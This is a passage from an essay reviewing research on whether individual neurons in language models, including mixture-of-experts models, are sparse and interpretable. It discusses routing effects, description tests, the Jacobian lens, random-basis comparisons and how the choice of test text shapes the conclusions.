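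These figures are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because their circuit only had to distinguish "are" from "is", with the other neurons held at their averages. Keeping the loss low requires preserving the probabilities of every possible next token, with the other neurons set to zero.

The 92.2% also depends on which neurons one counts. According to inneratom-ai, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied keeps about 18% of its active neurons if we include the shared expert. This is correct if the shared expert has 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 0.18. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the budget, which is still sparse, but less so than the 92.2% figure.

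### How the router can make neurons look selective

Neurons inside experts often look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. This may be partly because they receive only some of the text. Suppose a neuron would respond equally to commas, the name "John" and the word "return". If the router sends only punctuation to its expert, researchers will see it respond only to commas.

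To test this, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with K-means clustering instead of using the router's groups. The neurons looked almost as selective within these clusters as within the router's groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from looking at a narrow set of similar tokens.

The sorting is part of how the model works. If a neuron never receives "John", its response to "John" can't affect any prediction, so I think a description of the neuron's function can leave that response out. But this doesn't support the claim that neurons are special, because a random direction in the same expert would receive the same narrow set of tokens and would look more selective too.

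It is also unclear how far the explanation applies to the model Tigges and colleagues studied. inneratom-ai hasn't run the K-means test on it, and reports that the model's routing depends much less on which token is being processed. Researchers also disagree about routing in general. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that some studies link routing to token identity and the geometry of the hidden state, which raises doubts about whether experts specialise in subjects such as law or medicine.

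### Describing when a neuron is active

A model could need few neurons per token even if nobody could interpret them, so Tigges and colleagues also examined what the neurons do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive its strong activations and which later ones use its output. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Activations on two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both.

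Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Neurons with more than one important mode had only a few.

They then had AI agents investigate each neuron and write a short description of it. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when telling passages that activate the neuron from random text.

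This test is easy on random text because a description such as "trains" might separate passages about railways from everything else, even if the neuron responds only to steam engines. Accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages. The judge would correctly identify 95 active passages but also raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be right.

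The score also depends on who writes the descriptions and which activations they have to cover. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested 100 neurons in a model that limits how many neurons can be active at once. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron, then used the description to sort 10 active examples from 10 silent ones. Its average accuracy was 0.866, 43% higher than for an ordinary model with a similar loss. That puts the ordinary model at only about 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The models and methods differ too much to compare this directly with 95%, but it shows that ordinary neurons don't always score well.

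Tigges and colleagues also ran a more demanding simulation test. Unlike the detection test, it tests whether the neuron's activity level can be predicted from the description, and it gives more weight to the activations that affect the model's predictions. They removed a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted token by token from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement would have undone. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement would undo 0.008 of that, the simulated neuron would undo about 0.0058.

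The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions are useful beyond the examples the agents started from. But a passage that strongly activates one mode of a neuron can't show whether the neuron has others.

All three tests concentrate on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this by reporting that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. But *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Oikarinen and Weng, found that a neuron's highest activations accounted for a very small share of its effect, and that lower activations often came from very different inputs.

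The disagreement may depend partly on the cutoff each team used for strong activations. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in 1,000 and an activation of 1 on one token in 10, the weaker activations add up to ten times as much. The top 0.1% would look unimportant, although much of the neuron's effect might fall within the top few percent. If weaker activations matter, descriptions of the strongest ones miss part of what the neuron does. The same would be true in Elhage and colleagues' networks, where neurons had one large weight and several small ones.

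### Judging neurons by what they add

Shone and Dunlap argue that researchers should also look at what a neuron contributes to the output. Later layers receive only a multiple of the neuron's output vector, whatever activates the neuron.

They read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the model's later output, averaged over many positions in text. Applied to a neuron's output vector, it lists words that the neuron makes more likely.

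One neuron promotes "John" after prompts about both password cracking and the Gospels, but an existing automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. The neuron works through negative activations. If its output vector lowers the score for "John" by 0.5 per unit of activation, an activation of −3 raises that score by 1.5. Someone who read the vector without checking the sign of the activation would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

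Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This is good evidence against one version of superposition, in which a neuron's output vector often mixes unrelated concepts.

However, a neuron could still promote "John" when its activation is negative and something unrelated when it is positive, without ever promoting both at once. The test also leaves out what makes a neuron active. Researchers first doubted that neurons represent single concepts because unrelated inputs activated the same neuron. Knowing that a neuron promotes "John" wouldn't help us predict that it will be active in a prompt about cracking passwords, unless we already knew that a password-cracking program is called John the Ripper.

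The J-lens can describe a neuron only in words, and it uses the same matrix for every input. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the average contribute very noisy gradients. They improved the lens by fitting a separate matrix to each cluster of activations, combining the gradients in a way that mostly discards the noisy ones, and filtering out spurious words.

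Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Arora and colleagues found something similar with their Dallas question, where different neurons represented Texas, capitals and Austin. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons without each neuron being an arbitrary mixture of concepts.

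### Neurons compared with other axes

Most of these results describe neurons without comparing them with other directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a random direction in BERT can also appear to have a clear meaning. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of circuits, but the figures in their summary, such as 95% and 73%, are for neurons alone.

Sparsity in the neuron basis needs to be compared with sparsity in a random basis, because activations look somewhat sparse even along arbitrary axes. If we rotate an activation vector at random, its coordinates roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. The largest 7.8% in magnitude, the share that Tigges and colleagues kept, would hold about 38% of the vector's squared length. To test the neuron basis directly, one could rotate the activations at random, set the weakest 92.2% of coordinates to zero, rotate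 back and measure the loss. If the loss rose by much more than 2.9%, the neuron axes would be responsible for the difference.

Arora and colleagues' circuits are harder to explain without special axes, because 200 units is a very small share of the total. Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and a random rotation would spread each neuron's effect over all 14,336 new axes. A circuit of 200 rotated axes would then probably capture very little. Arora and colleagues instead compare neurons with the coordinates of the layers' outputs. Their result also suggests that the neuron axes are special, but the outputs aren't a rotation of the same activations, since they have only 4,096 coordinates.

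Even so, a sparse circuit shows only that the model's computation uses those axes. It doesn't show that each axis has one meaning, because a neuron that responded to plural subjects and to ten unrelated things would still belong in the agreement circuit.

Shone and Dunlap's result indirectly suggests that a neuron usually adds fewer concepts than a rotated axis does. A rotated axis writes a mixture of all the neurons' output vectors, so an axis halfway between a neuron that adds "John" and one that adds "blue" adds both. If nearly every neuron adds one concept, and different neurons add different ones, most rotated axes must add several. But this argument depends on interpreting the output vectors correctly. Words with similar meanings often have similar vectors, so even a random vector might produce a list of words that looks coherent. Researchers could test for this by reading the rotated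 vectors with the same lens and judging them alongside the neurons' vectors without knowing which are which.

Neurons don't always do better than learned directions, which are a tougher comparison than random ones. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons have the practical advantage of needing no extra training, but the detection results suggest that some useful information is easier to read from a combination of neurons than from one.

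### Whether the test text decides the answer

All these measurements depend on the text that researchers choose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the work by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues, argues that this choice is especially important because people want interpretability to warn them about unexpected behaviour. An explanation that works on familiar text might fail in the cases where it is needed. As a simple test, testingthewaters asks whether we can predict the model's behaviour better from the explanation than from reading the prompt.

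The post proposes several kinds of text to try:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

There are reasons to take the objection seriously, although testingthewaters ran no experiments and didn't show that the results would be different on such text. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of a direction changed from one source of sentences to another, and Shilov and colleagues' groups of neurons changed with the passages they used to find them. Unusual prompts might also cause the router to send tokens to experts that rarely receive them, and a neuron that looked selective on ordinary text could then respond to something new.

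Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Researchers train them on a particular collection of text, so the dictionary itself depends on that choice, whereas the neurons stay the same and only their descriptions might need to change. Superposition predicts the most sharing in the rarest text, so testing neurons on that text would help decide between superposition and recursive generalization. It would also show how far the descriptions can be trusted.
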